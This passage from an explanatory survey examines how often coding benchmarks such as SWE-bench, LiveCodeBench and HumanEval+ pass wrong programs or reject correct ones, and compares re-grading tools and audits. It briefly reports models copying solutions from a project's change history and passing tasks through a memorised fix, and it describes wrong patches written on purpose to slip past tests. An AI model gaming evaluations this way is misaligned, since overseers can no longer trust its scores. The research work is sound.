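*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found far fewer false passes when models repaired programs instead of writing them. Its tasks give a model a program with deliberately inserted bugs. The researchers took 216 repaired programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests but differed from the original correct program, and submitted them to LeetCode. The site rejected four, or 1.85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.7%. The share among all passing repairs would be lower, because the sample left out repairs identical to the original.

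The researchers suggest that the rate is low because a repair starts from a nearly correct program, so the tests only have to check the model's changes, which are usually small. Consistent with this, the four rejected programs contained more unnecessary changes. Their average precision, roughly the share of a model's edits that the repair needed, was 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the accepted programs. The explanation is plausible, but four programs are weak evidence for it.

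Expert programmers had also read 100 repairs that passed their tests and found no errors. If 1.85% of those repairs had been wrong, a random sample of 100 would have contained no wrong ones about 15% of the time. The readers may therefore have missed nothing, despite LeetCode's four rejections.

For comparison, the paper says that LiveCodeBench has a false positive rate of 6.5% for code written from scratch, "in a sample of 101 examples", and cites Ma and colleagues. The 2025 version of their paper gives no such rate. The figure probably comes from their results for the 101 shared AtCoder problems, where SAGA's tests caught 93.44% of the known wrong submissions and so missed 6.56%. If that is the source, the two numbers measure different things:

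| | 1.85% | 6.5%, by its probable source |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the programs | models repairing code | human contestants |
| Tests that let them through | LiveCodeBench | SAGA |
| Number in the denominator | 216 passing programs | all known wrong submissions to 101 problems |
| Type of rate | wrong share of passes | false-pass rate |

LiveCodeBench's own tests missed 21.15% of the same wrong submissions. Of the model-written code that passed LiveCodeBench, LeetCode rejected 20% and 40%, which is the closer comparison. This comparison supports the view that false passes are rarer among repairs, and the difference may be much larger than the paper assumed.

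### Accepted programs that somebody later broke

All these checks treat a contest site's verdict as correct, but the site's tests are finite too. Codeforces lets contestants "hack" one another's accepted programs by submitting an input that makes them fail. *Codehacks* (2025) counted 1,002,339 such attempts, of which 393,382 succeeded. That is about 39%, although the paper prints 42.1%. Contestants target programs they suspect are faulty, so this rate does not measure the share of accepted programs that were wrong.

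Another site, the Universal Online Judge, also accepts breaking inputs from its users. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,046 submissions that had passed the site's standard tests but failed on an input that a user later found. The collection contains only faulty programs, so it can't show how common they are. Without running any code, Claude Opus 4.8 produced a breaking input for 67% of them, compared with 77% of 479 submissions that the standard tests had rejected. The faults that the tests missed were therefore only somewhat harder for the model to find.

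In that experiment every program was faulty. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), which introduced the benchmark TestCase-Eval, sets a similar task, in which the model gets one faulty program and may submit one input to break it. Auditing passing programs is harder, because most of them may be correct. Deng and colleagues tested this with 630 programs for the harder problems of the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad. The official judge had accepted a third of the programs, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged 82% of the 630 correctly. If only a few per cent of passing programs are wrong, a reader who misjudges 18% of programs can't reliably measure that share unless each reported fault comes with an input that proves it.

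Such an input can show that the official verdict was wrong. Deng and colleagues' grading allowed for this, and they describe two cases in which a valid input broke a program that the official tests had accepted. *CodeHacker* (2026) looked for disagreements on a larger scale in CodeContests+, a later extension of CodeContests. In about 6,000 cases, the verdict of its tests contradicted the label recording whether the program was correct. Expert programmers checked 600 randomly chosen breaking inputs from CodeHacker and found that all were valid and made the target program fail.

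The AtCoder audit by Xie and colleagues comes closest to an error rate for official tests. One coding agent's tests exposed the 589 wrong programs described earlier, which were spread over 74 of the 106 problems. Of these programs, 545 gave wrong answers and 44 crashed. Four other agents found 317 more, bringing the total to 906. The audit covered 20,375 submissions, so at least 4.4% of these programs by human contestants were wrong although AtCoder had accepted them. LeetCode's tests may have similar gaps, in which case more than four of the 216 repaired programs were wrong.

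## Accepted repository patches, graded again and reviewed by maintainers

Most of the programs discussed so far were single functions or complete competition entries. Programmers also spend much of their time changing existing code, and the benchmark SWE-bench tests whether models can do that. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects, including the web framework Django. Each task starts with an issue (a bug report or request filed with the project) and the code from before the fix. An agent (a language model that can search files, edit them and run commands) then produces a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The patch that the project's developers adopted serves as the reference solution.

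### How SWE-bench grades a patch

Developers usually submit tests with a fix. SWE-bench hides these tests from the agent and uses them to grade its patch. Some of the tests fail on the old code and pass with the developers' fix. The agent's patch must make all of these pass, which rules out a patch that does nothing. Others pass both before and after the fix and must still pass with the agent's patch. These tests can catch damage to working features.

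The developers wrote the new tests to confirm a fix they had already chosen, which may take only one check of the reported symptom. Other programmers can remove the same symptom in different ways, and may make mistakes that the original developers had no reason to test for. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in Django. The issue led to a new output format for `escape()`, a function that makes text safe to show on a web page. Because `urlize()` reverses the escaping before it processes web addresses, the developers changed that function too. An agent called Trae changed only `escape()`, and its patch passed because the tests checked only the output of `escape()`.

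Most evaluations use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that 93 developers hired by OpenAI checked by hand. The developers screened out tasks with vague issues or with tests that would reject correct patches, but this did not make the remaining tests better at catching incorrect patches.

The grading procedure also skips many existing tests, because it runs only the test files that the developers changed with their fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took 877 patches by three agents that had passed on Verified and ran all the available tests in each project. Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed a test that the developers' patch passes, and the agents' scores fell by 4.5 percentage points on average. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found that SWE-bench's software, which reads test results from a printed log, misread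 the names of tests whose entries ran over two lines. Correcting this and similar errors turned 79 accepted patches on Verified into failures.

Wang and colleagues then looked for faults that no existing test catches. Their tool, PatchDiff, uses a language model to write tests that pass with one of two patches and fail with the other. They found that 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%) behaved differently from the developers' patches. Different behaviour can still be correct, so they read 77 of the 260. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not tell whether the other 51 were correct.

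If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 are certainly wrong. Adding the 23 patches that failed only the project's own tests gives 97, or 11% of all 877. Counting every unsettled case as wrong would raise the share to about 31%. The 29.6% figure is the share of patches that behave differently, though Li and colleagues cite it as the share that are incorrect. The low estimate of 11% is close to the result of an earlier hand check cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), in which 12.75% of 251 patches by an agent using GPT-4 were wrong but still passed.

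### Wrong patches written to slip past the tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for Verified in two stages, with GPT-5 writing the tests.

In the first stage, GPT-5 reads the issue, the developers' patch and their tests, and writes more tests that cover unusual cases. It then revises any test that depends on incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message. Next, a program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 writes more tests for any of these lines that no test has executed.

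Executing a line does not guarantee that a test checks its result, so in the second stage GPT-5 has to write a patch that is wrong but still passes the original tests. One issue, for example, was a request for the astronomy library Astropy to ignore the difference between upper and lower case in a type of data file, where the word "NO" marks a missing value. GPT-5's wrong patch accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No", and the original tests used only the first two. Three models decide by majority vote whether each such patch behaves differently from the developers' patch and is relevant to the issue. If a wrong patch also passes the tests from the first stage, GPT-5 writes a new test to reject it. If the models judge a patch equivalent to the developers' but the new tests reject it, GPT-5 loosens the tests.

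The researchers ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 agents ranked highest at the end of 2025. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.78%. TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code fell from first place to fifth, as its score dropped from 78.80% to 62.20%. The 30 agents' scores fell by 14.56 points on average.

One task concerns how Django passes a database password to PostgreSQL's command-line program. The developers' patch puts the password in an environment variable, a named setting that one program hands to another. Python accepts only text there, so the patch first converts the password with `str()`. Twenty-five agent patches left out the conversion. They passed the original tests, which used only text passwords such as "secret", but failed when SWE-ABS tested a whole number. The fault is real, but the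 paper's summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords, so a lenient reader could see it as a rare oversight in a patch that otherwise does what the issue asks. Li and colleagues found a different gap in this task's original tests, which do not cover the case where the environment variable already has a value.

Much of the drop in scores came from simply asking GPT-5 for more tests, the first batch of which lowered the average score by 10.34 points. Adding tests for unexecuted lines brought the loss to 11.30 points, and using the deliberately wrong patches brought it to 14.56. Coverage was also the least effective criterion when Liu and colleagues chose tests for HumanEval+.

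If the new tests are right, we can also calculate both error rates for the original tests from the published scores. The last three rows are for models that could use only a command line.

| Agent or model | Tasks passed, original tests | Tasks passed, SWE-ABS | Wrong share of passes | False-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 394 | 311 | 21% | 44% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 387 | 327 | 16% | 35% |
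| Claude 4.5 Opus | 372 | 290 | 22% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 116 | 84 | 28% | 8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 | 28 | 30% | 3% |

As on HumanEval, the original tests miss a much larger share of mistakes by strong agents than by weak ones, but the weakest models' passing patches are wrong most often. The top 30 agents all changed rank, but their original scores spanned only 8.4 points. None of the 29 models limited to a command line moved more than three places, and their original scores ranged from 8% to 74.4%. Weak tests therefore affect rankings most when the agents' scores are close.

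Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger changes in four programming languages. The average loss was 16.46 points, so the harder tasks did not have better tests. The new tests rejected at least one accepted patch on 97 of the 150 tasks (65%). The share in Verified was 50% (251 of 500 tasks), but the two shares are not comparable because the Pro sample includes only tasks that some agent had passed.

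### Whether the new tests accept other correct patches

A test that fits the developers' patch too closely rejects correct alternatives and makes agents look worse than they are. SWE-ABS checked for this by inspecting the results for all 500 tasks by hand, and found 53 with tests tied to details of the developers' patch. For example, one issue reported that the testing tool pytest crashed when displaying certain data. The developers' fix happened to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, and a generated test then rejected any patch that displayed more. SWE-ABS revised or removed such tests before computing the results above.

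They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, point out that this is the share of tasks with a problematic test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject, which remains unknown.

Leaving out the 53 tasks gives a more cautious result. The tests then reject 1,683 patches, or 15% of the 11,041, and the average loss is 11.22 points. The other 501 rejections come from 45 tasks with repaired tests, about 11 per task, compared with 8 on the remaining tasks. The rate may be higher because some of the repaired tests are still too strict, or because the original tests for those tasks were especially weak.

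Two further checks don't establish whether the final verdicts on agents' patches are right. A human judged whether 100 of GPT-5's artificial patches behaved differently from the developers' patches, and agreed with the models on 98. This supports the second stage's voting but doesn't test the final verdicts. Two of the researchers also sorted 100 rejected agent patches by type of error, but they had no category for a patch that was correct after all.

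They found few mistakes at the edges of lists and ranges. Of the 100, one was an off-by-one error and six were boundary errors, while 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed only part of the problem. One logic error involved the Django button that saves a copy of a record as a new one. The button should require only permission to add records, but the agent also required permission to change them.

### Ten tasks, 26 tasks or half the benchmark

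Estimates of how many Verified tasks have weak tests range from 2% to 77%, mainly because researchers define a weak test suite differently.

UTBoost, an earlier tool with the same first author as SWE-ABS, uses GPT-4o to add tests to a project. If an accepted patch and the developers' patch get different results on the new tests, two researchers read both patches and decide whether the original tests were inadequate. In one task, a function in the plotting library seaborn had to handle missing values. Both inputs in the original test had missing values, so a patch passed even though it stopped with an error when only one input had them. Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 of the 500 tasks. Agents had written 584 patches that passed the original tests for these tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) failed the new tests.

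The SWE-ABS paper credits UTBoost with only 10 tasks. The count of 26 is based on patches by 45 agents on the December 2024 leaderboard, when the best score was 55%. SWE-ABS counts a task only if the new tests reject a patch that passed the original tests and came from one of the 30 leading agents a year later. If those stronger agents solved the other 16 tasks properly, UTBoost's tests would reject none of their patches and the tasks would drop out of the count, even though the original tests are as weak as before. Neither paper gives this explanation, but it fits the two definitions. The SWE-ABS paper's claim of a 25-fold improvement over UTBoost uses the count of 10. Using 26 would reduce the improvement to about tenfold, but would mix the two definitions.

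PROBE, a tool by Li and colleagues, finds weak tests without needing any agents' patches. It makes small changes to the developers' patch, some by fixed rules and some with GPT-5-mini, and runs the original tests on each altered version. In 385 of the 500 tasks, at least one altered version passed even though the tool's filters had classed it as behaving differently from the developers' patch. The researchers examined the gaps in 77 of these tasks. In 43, the tests covered too few kinds of input, and in 15 they didn't run part of the code that the fix had changed. In most of the others, the assertions checked too little.

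PROBE then writes tests that the developers' patch passes and at least one altered version fails. It also rewrites the developers' patch without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, and drops any test that the rewritten patch fails. A language model screens out other tests that depend on how the developers wrote the code. This left 1,014 tests for 211 tasks. Among the accepted patches by ten leading agents, 329 failed these tests, and the agents' scores fell by 4.2 to 9.0 points.

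Two of the researchers examined 66 of the rejected patches and judged all of them invalid, although elsewhere the paper mentions one ambiguous case. Zero errors in 66 would put the false rejection rate below about 4.5% with 95% confidence, but the researchers were judging their own tool. These judgements can be hard. In one example, the original tests for a scikit-learn task gave the same result whether a patch rounded a number or truncated it, and PROBE added a test that distinguishes the two. Such a test is fair only if the issue or the documentation specifies which behaviour is correct.

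The counts, from lowest to highest, are:

| Source of the count | Tasks | What makes a task count |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost's tests, counted for SWE-ABS | 10 (2%) | they reject a passing patch by one of 30 agents from 2025 |
| UTBoost's own count | 26 (5%) | they expose a patch by one of 45 agents from 2024, and two readers agree |
| PROBE's final tests | 211 (42%) | a new test rejects an artificial wrong patch |
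| SWE-ABS | 251 (50%) | its tests reject a passing patch by one of 30 agents |
| PROBE's altered patches | 385 (77%) | an artificial wrong patch passes the original tests |

The two highest counts include every task with at least one wrong patch. With 30 agents, SWE-ABS counts a task even if 29 of them solved it correctly, so the share of tasks counted grows with the number of agents, much as pass@k grows with *k*. This is why half of the tasks can have weak tests while the average agent's score drops by only about 15 points.

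The definitions don't explain everything, since the tools also give the same agents different scores:

| Agent | Original | UTBoost, in SWE-ABS | UTBoost, in PROBE | PROBE | SWE-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 72.4 | 62.2 |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8 | 75.6 | 73.4 | 68.8 | 61.2 |
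| EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8 | 76.2 | 74.6 | 69.4 | 63.8 |
| ACoder | 76.4 | 75.8 | 74.6 | 69.0 | 61.8 |

UTBoost rejected 129 patches by ten agents when Li and colleagues ran it with GPT-5-mini, compared with 105 patches by 30 agents in the SWE-ABS comparison. Part of the apparent advantage of newer tools may therefore come from newer models. UTBoost's makers originally read the disagreements, and if nobody did so in Li and colleagues' comparison, the 129 may include some correct patches.

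UTBoost and PROBE rejected only 14 of the same patches, so each missed most of what the other found. SWE-ABS lowered these agents' scores by about twice as many points as PROBE did, either because it found more faults or because it rejected more correct patches. The two also rank the five agents in the table differently. TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code comes first with PROBE's tests and third with SWE-ABS's. Stronger tests have shown that the original ranking is unreliable, but they haven't established a new one.

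### What maintainers would merge

A maintainer of an open-source project normally reviews each patch and decides whether to merge it into the main code. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a study in which four maintainers reviewed patches for SWE-bench Verified as they would in their own work. Two maintained scikit-learn, one the documentation tool Sphinx and one pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025, without being told which patches came from a model.

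They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have turned down about half of the patches that had passed the tests. The average gap between the test score and the maintainers' score was 24 points with the adjustment and 35 without it. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to turn down a good patch by a model as a good one by a human.

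A rejected patch was not necessarily a false pass. The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality:** the patch did not resolve the issue, or the solution had bugs.
- **Breaking other code:** the patch caused failures elsewhere in the project.
- **Code quality:** the code was too long, for example, or did not follow the project's conventions.

The first two reasons concern wrong behaviour, which a stronger test suite could in principle catch. The third can apply to a patch that works perfectly, so one half is too high an estimate of the share of passing patches that behave wrongly. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in core functionality. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Opus, the main change was that patches that would have failed the tests now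 passed and had only quality problems. GPT-5 did clearly worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

METR does not conclude that the models cannot write mergeable code, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after a review. Better prompting might also fix many of the quality problems. Unlike in a normal review, the maintainers were judging patches for old issues, could not run the usual automatic checks, and might have recognised some of the human patches. The study covered 95 tasks, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better. METR found only weak evidence that the maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than the test scores.

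METR also counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. It checked 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one issue. However, it did not choose these patches at random, and OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench tasks looked for that kind of error much more thoroughly.

SWE-ABS covers the same 95 tasks, so the two methods can be compared by project:

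| Project | Tasks | Tasks on which SWE-ABS rejected an accepted patch | Gap between tests and maintainers, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 32 | 28% | 18 |
| Sphinx | 44 | 80% | 23 |
| pytest | 19 | 47% | 43 |

Sphinx had by far the largest share of tasks with weak tests, but the gap was widest for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed patches for each of these two projects, so one strict reviewer could explain the difference. Code quality, which the tests don't measure, could also explain it.

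Anyone can check the results of re-grading, because each rejected patch comes with a test it fails. SWE-ABS wrote new tests for all 500 tasks for about $1,250, and the same tests can grade any later agent. Maintainers can recognise a correct patch that differs from the developers' own, and can object to duplicated code or a change that will cause trouble later. But they disagree with one another and may overlook a bug that a test would expose.

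### When a project's own tests miss the fault

Each SWE-bench task includes at least one test that fails until someone fixes the issue. In the study by Chong and colleagues, many of the changes to C projects came without such a test, so the projects' test suites passed many patches that two doctoral students judged wrong after inspecting them by hand.

Most of the false passes came from the two largest projects, FFmpeg and wolfSSL. On FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, GPT-4o's code passed the project's test suite all 56 times the researchers ran it. The inspectors judged only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg patches correct, so at least 46 of the 56 passing patches were wrong. On wolfSSL, a security library, 17 patches passed, but the inspectors judged only 3 of 22 correct. Adding up the minimum for each project shows that at least 69 of GPT-4o's 124 passing patches were wrong, 60 of them in these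 two projects. The minimum of 64 given earlier is lower because it was calculated from the overall totals, and the inspectors accepted more patches for one project, Bison, than had passed its tests.

The inspectors also found that 18 of the FFmpeg patches could not compile because they used undeclared names. Yet none of the 56 test runs stopped with a compile error. Either all 18 were among the 19 changes without a test run, or the build left out the files that the model had changed, in which case the tests could not have caught any mistake in those files.

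The two students agreed on every patch, but they were not maintainers of these projects. The models were GPT-4o and two small open models, which had one attempt at each change and could not run the tests. Agents that can run code would probably avoid the compile errors, but a test suite that never runs the code they changed would not reveal other mistakes in it.

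## Tests that reject correct programs

Adding tests can lower a model's score either by catching wrong programs that the old tests missed or by rejecting correct ones. A lower score alone therefore can't show that the model writes more bugs than people thought, and this is the main objection to the re-grading studies.

The objection gets stronger as test suites grow. A program has to pass every test, so one mistaken test rejects all correct programs for that task. Suppose each test independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of requiring a wrong output. A suite of ten tests then has about a 0.1% chance of containing a mistake, and a suite of 764, the average for HumanEval+, has about a 7% chance. Real mistakes cluster, though, because one faulty reference solution can produce hundreds of wrong expected outputs for a single task.

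### Wrong reference solutions

Liu and colleagues wrote their own solution to every HumanEval task and compared its outputs with the original reference solution's. They found 18 defects in the originals, equal to 11% of the tasks. Ten were logic errors, five were failures to handle unusual inputs, such as an empty list, and three made the program slow.

One of the errors of logic is in task 124, which asks whether a date written as month-day-year is valid. The reference solution rejects a date if either of two conditions is true. The first should apply only to months with 31 days, and the second, shown here, only to months with 30:

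```python
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

But Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so it reads this as `(month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1) or day > 30`. The part after `or` then applies to every month. The first condition has the same form, with a limit of 31. For 12-31-1999, the two conditions work out like this:

| Part of the condition | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
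| The month is in the list | true | false |
| The day is below 1 | false | false |
| The day is above the limit | false (31 > 31) | true (31 > 30) |
| Whole condition, as Python reads it | false | true |
| Whole condition, with `or` in parentheses | false | false |

The second condition is true, so the function returns `False` for New Year's Eve. It does the same for the 31st of every month that has one.

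None of HumanEval's original tests exposes this mistake, and the original grader doesn't run the reference solution for this task, so correct programs still pass. But if the old reference were used to make new tests, a test with 12-31-1999 would expect `False`, reject every correct program and accept any program with the same mistake. Liu and colleagues avoided this by using their own solutions, but a mistake shared by the old and new solutions would have gone undetected.

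The three slow references are less of a problem, because a slow program can still give the right output. HumanEval+ bases its time limit on how long the reference takes, so a slow reference would make the limit more lenient.

### Invalid inputs and several right answers

Even if the reference solution is correct, a test is unfair when its input breaks the rules of the task. The random changes that produced many of the CodeContests inputs sometimes put a zero where the problem requires a positive whole number. Correct programs may handle such an input differently, so a test that accepts only one particular result will reject some of them. Tests can also reject correct programs when a problem allows several right answers but the tests store only one.

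Researchers ran the dataset's tests on the solutions it lists as correct. Of the 122 test problems with solutions in Python 3, 35 (29%) had at least one listed solution that failed. This is a share of problems, so it doesn't show what share of correct programs the tests reject. A few of the failing solutions may be wrong, because the contest site that accepted them has imperfect tests too. Still, the result shows the limits of the makers' screening, which used 30 correct solutions to check tests but didn't cover those collected from the site.

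The same researchers found that for 11.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller selection of SWE-bench tasks, running the tests repeatedly on one patch could give different results. Occasionally even the developers' own patch failed. In two tasks, the result depended on the order of a Python set. The developers' patches sorted the items and always passed, while some of the models' patches left them unsorted and passed only when the order happened to match what the test expected.

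### Two faults in LiveCodeBench's grading

The program that runs the tests can also be at fault. In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) used the 100 most recent hard problems in LiveCodeBench to test a method in which several copies of a model divide up a problem and share notes. While reading the transcripts, they noticed two faults in the grading.

LiveCodeBench runs each program inside the grader's own process and replaces standard input with an imitation. In that imitation, `sys.stdin.buffer.readline()`, a common way to read a line in Python, returned the first line every time. Suppose a program should read a count and then add up that many numbers, and its input is 3, 10, 20 and 30 on separate lines. A correct program that uses this call reads the 3 as the count, then reads it three more times and prints 9 instead of 60. Of the 5,425 programs from the six models in the main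 experiment, 371 read their input this way. The grader failed 86% of them, compared with 18% of the others.

The second fault was in the answer keys. The grader compares a program's output with a single stored text, but four of the 100 problems accept more than one answer. Three ask for any arrangement that achieves the best possible value, and the fourth asks for a decimal number and allows a small error. Gao and colleagues repaired both faults and graded the affected programs again. These are the results for five of the models with one call per problem, in per cent and percentage points:

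| Model | Original score | Gain from repairing the input | Gain from repairing the keys | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 88.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 78.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 69.8 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 80.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.4 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 70.4 |

The answer keys lowered every model's score by about the same amount. The input fault did not affect Fable 5, which never reads input in the way that triggers it, but it lowered GPT-5.6-Terra's score by more than eight points. Nearly half of the 17.6-point gap between these two models came from the grading, mostly because their coding styles differ. When Terra used the note-sharing method, repairing the input alone raised its score by 12.6 points.

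The corrections could only raise scores, because Gao and colleagues re-ran only programs that the original grader had failed. They did not correct false passes, which are also common on LiveCodeBench's hard problems, so the corrected scores may now be too high.

### Details the description never states

When developers write tests for their own fix, a test may call a function by the name they chose or require the exact wording of their error message. An agent that sees only the issue can't know that name or wording.

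The screening for SWE-bench Verified was supposed to solve the problem of tests that reject correct programs. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) reports that the reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for unclear descriptions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* notes that a badly configured test environment can also make tests fail regardless of the patch.

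Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate*, estimated that 5% to 10% of the 500 remaining tasks were still flawed. They read 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved and judged 14 of those 40 (35%) invalid.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a much higher figure. The February audit covered 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

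| Problem | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, belongs in the first row. The issue is a request for diagrams that use Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers added but which isn't named in the issue. If a patch has no function with that name, the import fails and the tests never start. A task from the mathematics library SymPy belongs in the second row. The developers fixed three problems in one function at the same time, and their tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one.

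OpenAI says at least 59.4% of the audited tasks have tests that reject correct work, but only the first two rows, which total 54.3%, clearly fit that description. Even if the 362 unaudited tasks were all sound, the 82 flawed tasks would be 16.4% of Verified, well above Brand and Denain's estimate. The choice of tasks doesn't explain the difference, because Brand and Denain read tasks that no leading agent had solved, where unfair tests should be more common, and still judged a smaller share invalid. The two teams probably disagreed about what an agent can reasonably infer from an issue and the surrounding code.

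Models pass some of the 82 flawed tasks. If they couldn't pass any, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best agents had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these, from Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Unfair tests therefore don't lower every score equally, because a model that has memorized the original fix can pass where a model that only solves the stated problem fails.

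OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation after auditing Pro's 731 public tasks and estimating that about 30% were broken. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks based on their descriptions, tests and models' attempts. Agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken (27.4%). Five engineers separately reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews put the count at 249 (34.1%). The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a broken task whose description specified one space while the hidden test expected two.

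A model can pass some broken tasks. The best model had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587, but the agents' review left only 531 that were not judged broken, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Overly weak tests could account for up to 30 of these. For the rest, the model may have guessed or remembered the missing detail. The Decoder also reports that some models had copied the solution from the project's change history, which had led the analysis firm Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark from its coding index.

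Two other audits of Pro didn't rely on OpenAI's filter. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a review of the whole set in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. The company Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random and had a language model judge the patches of ten model configurations. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. The sample was small, and Datacurve had an interest in the result because it makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE.

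### Why these audits found few weak test suites

OpenAI's July audit found far more unfair tests than weak ones. The agents identified low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the problem in 4.1% of Pro's tasks, and it was the engineers' most common choice for 9.4%. Yet tests generated by SWE-ABS rejected at least one accepted patch on 65% of the Pro tasks in its sample. The two projects selected different tasks and counted different things.

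Only the 286 flagged tasks received a full review. The filter could use models' failed attempts as evidence of an unfair test, which produces many of them, but the passes that a weak test produces look like ordinary success. SWE-ABS instead started with tasks that some agent had passed.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents*, checked SWE-Gym, a collection of repository tasks for training agents, for tests that accept wrong fixes and tests that reject correct ones. To find the second kind, two language models read the assertions that a fix has to satisfy. If either model flagged an assertion as possibly unfair, each model wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. A task counted as flawed only if its tests rejected one of these fixes and the model that wrote the fix judged it a reasonable reading of the issue.

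Of 2,001 tasks, 1,091 (55%) had tests that could reject correct programs. In a sample with fewer very hard tasks, the share was 74% among tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts and 20% among those it sometimes solved. By contrast, on tasks that had survived the audit, 26.1% of passing patches were wrong, and this share stayed between 19% and 36% regardless of how often the model passed. Reviewing only failures will therefore uncover many unfair tests but miss most of the tests that accept wrong programs.

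The 55% depends partly on the models' judgement and may be too high. Two of the researchers checked 45 suspect assertions without knowing the verdicts, and both agreed that the required detail was missing in 33. A second check supports the general finding. When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to a task's description, the small model passed 2.1 more of its eight attempts on average, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. On one task, adding a single sentence raised passes from zero to seven.

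The other difference is what counts as a weak test suite. OpenAI's engineers had to notice gaps by reading the tests, and a task entered the 9.4% only if low coverage was their most common label. A task whose tests they mostly labelled too strict was left out, even if those tests also had gaps. SWE-ABS counts a task as soon as one accepted patch fails one new test. Some of those new tests may be too strict, so 65% could be too high. The 4.1% and 9.4% figures are probably too low.

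Estimates of how often DeepSWE's graders accept wrong patches depend on what is counted. In Datacurve's comparison, the graders accepted wrong patches only 0.3% of the time. *Veritas* (2026) tested 106 of the benchmark's tasks by removing one block of edits from the reference patch, and 36 of the graders (34%) still gave the incomplete patch full marks. Both results can be right, because Datacurve counted patches written by agents, which may rarely leave out exactly that block, while *Veritas* counted a task whenever its grader passed one artificial patch. Some of the removed blocks may also have had no effect on the program's behaviour.

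### How to avoid false rejections

Input contracts like those in HumanEval+ would have removed the CodeContests inputs that had a zero where the problem required a positive number. They don't catch tests where the input is valid but the expected output is wrong.

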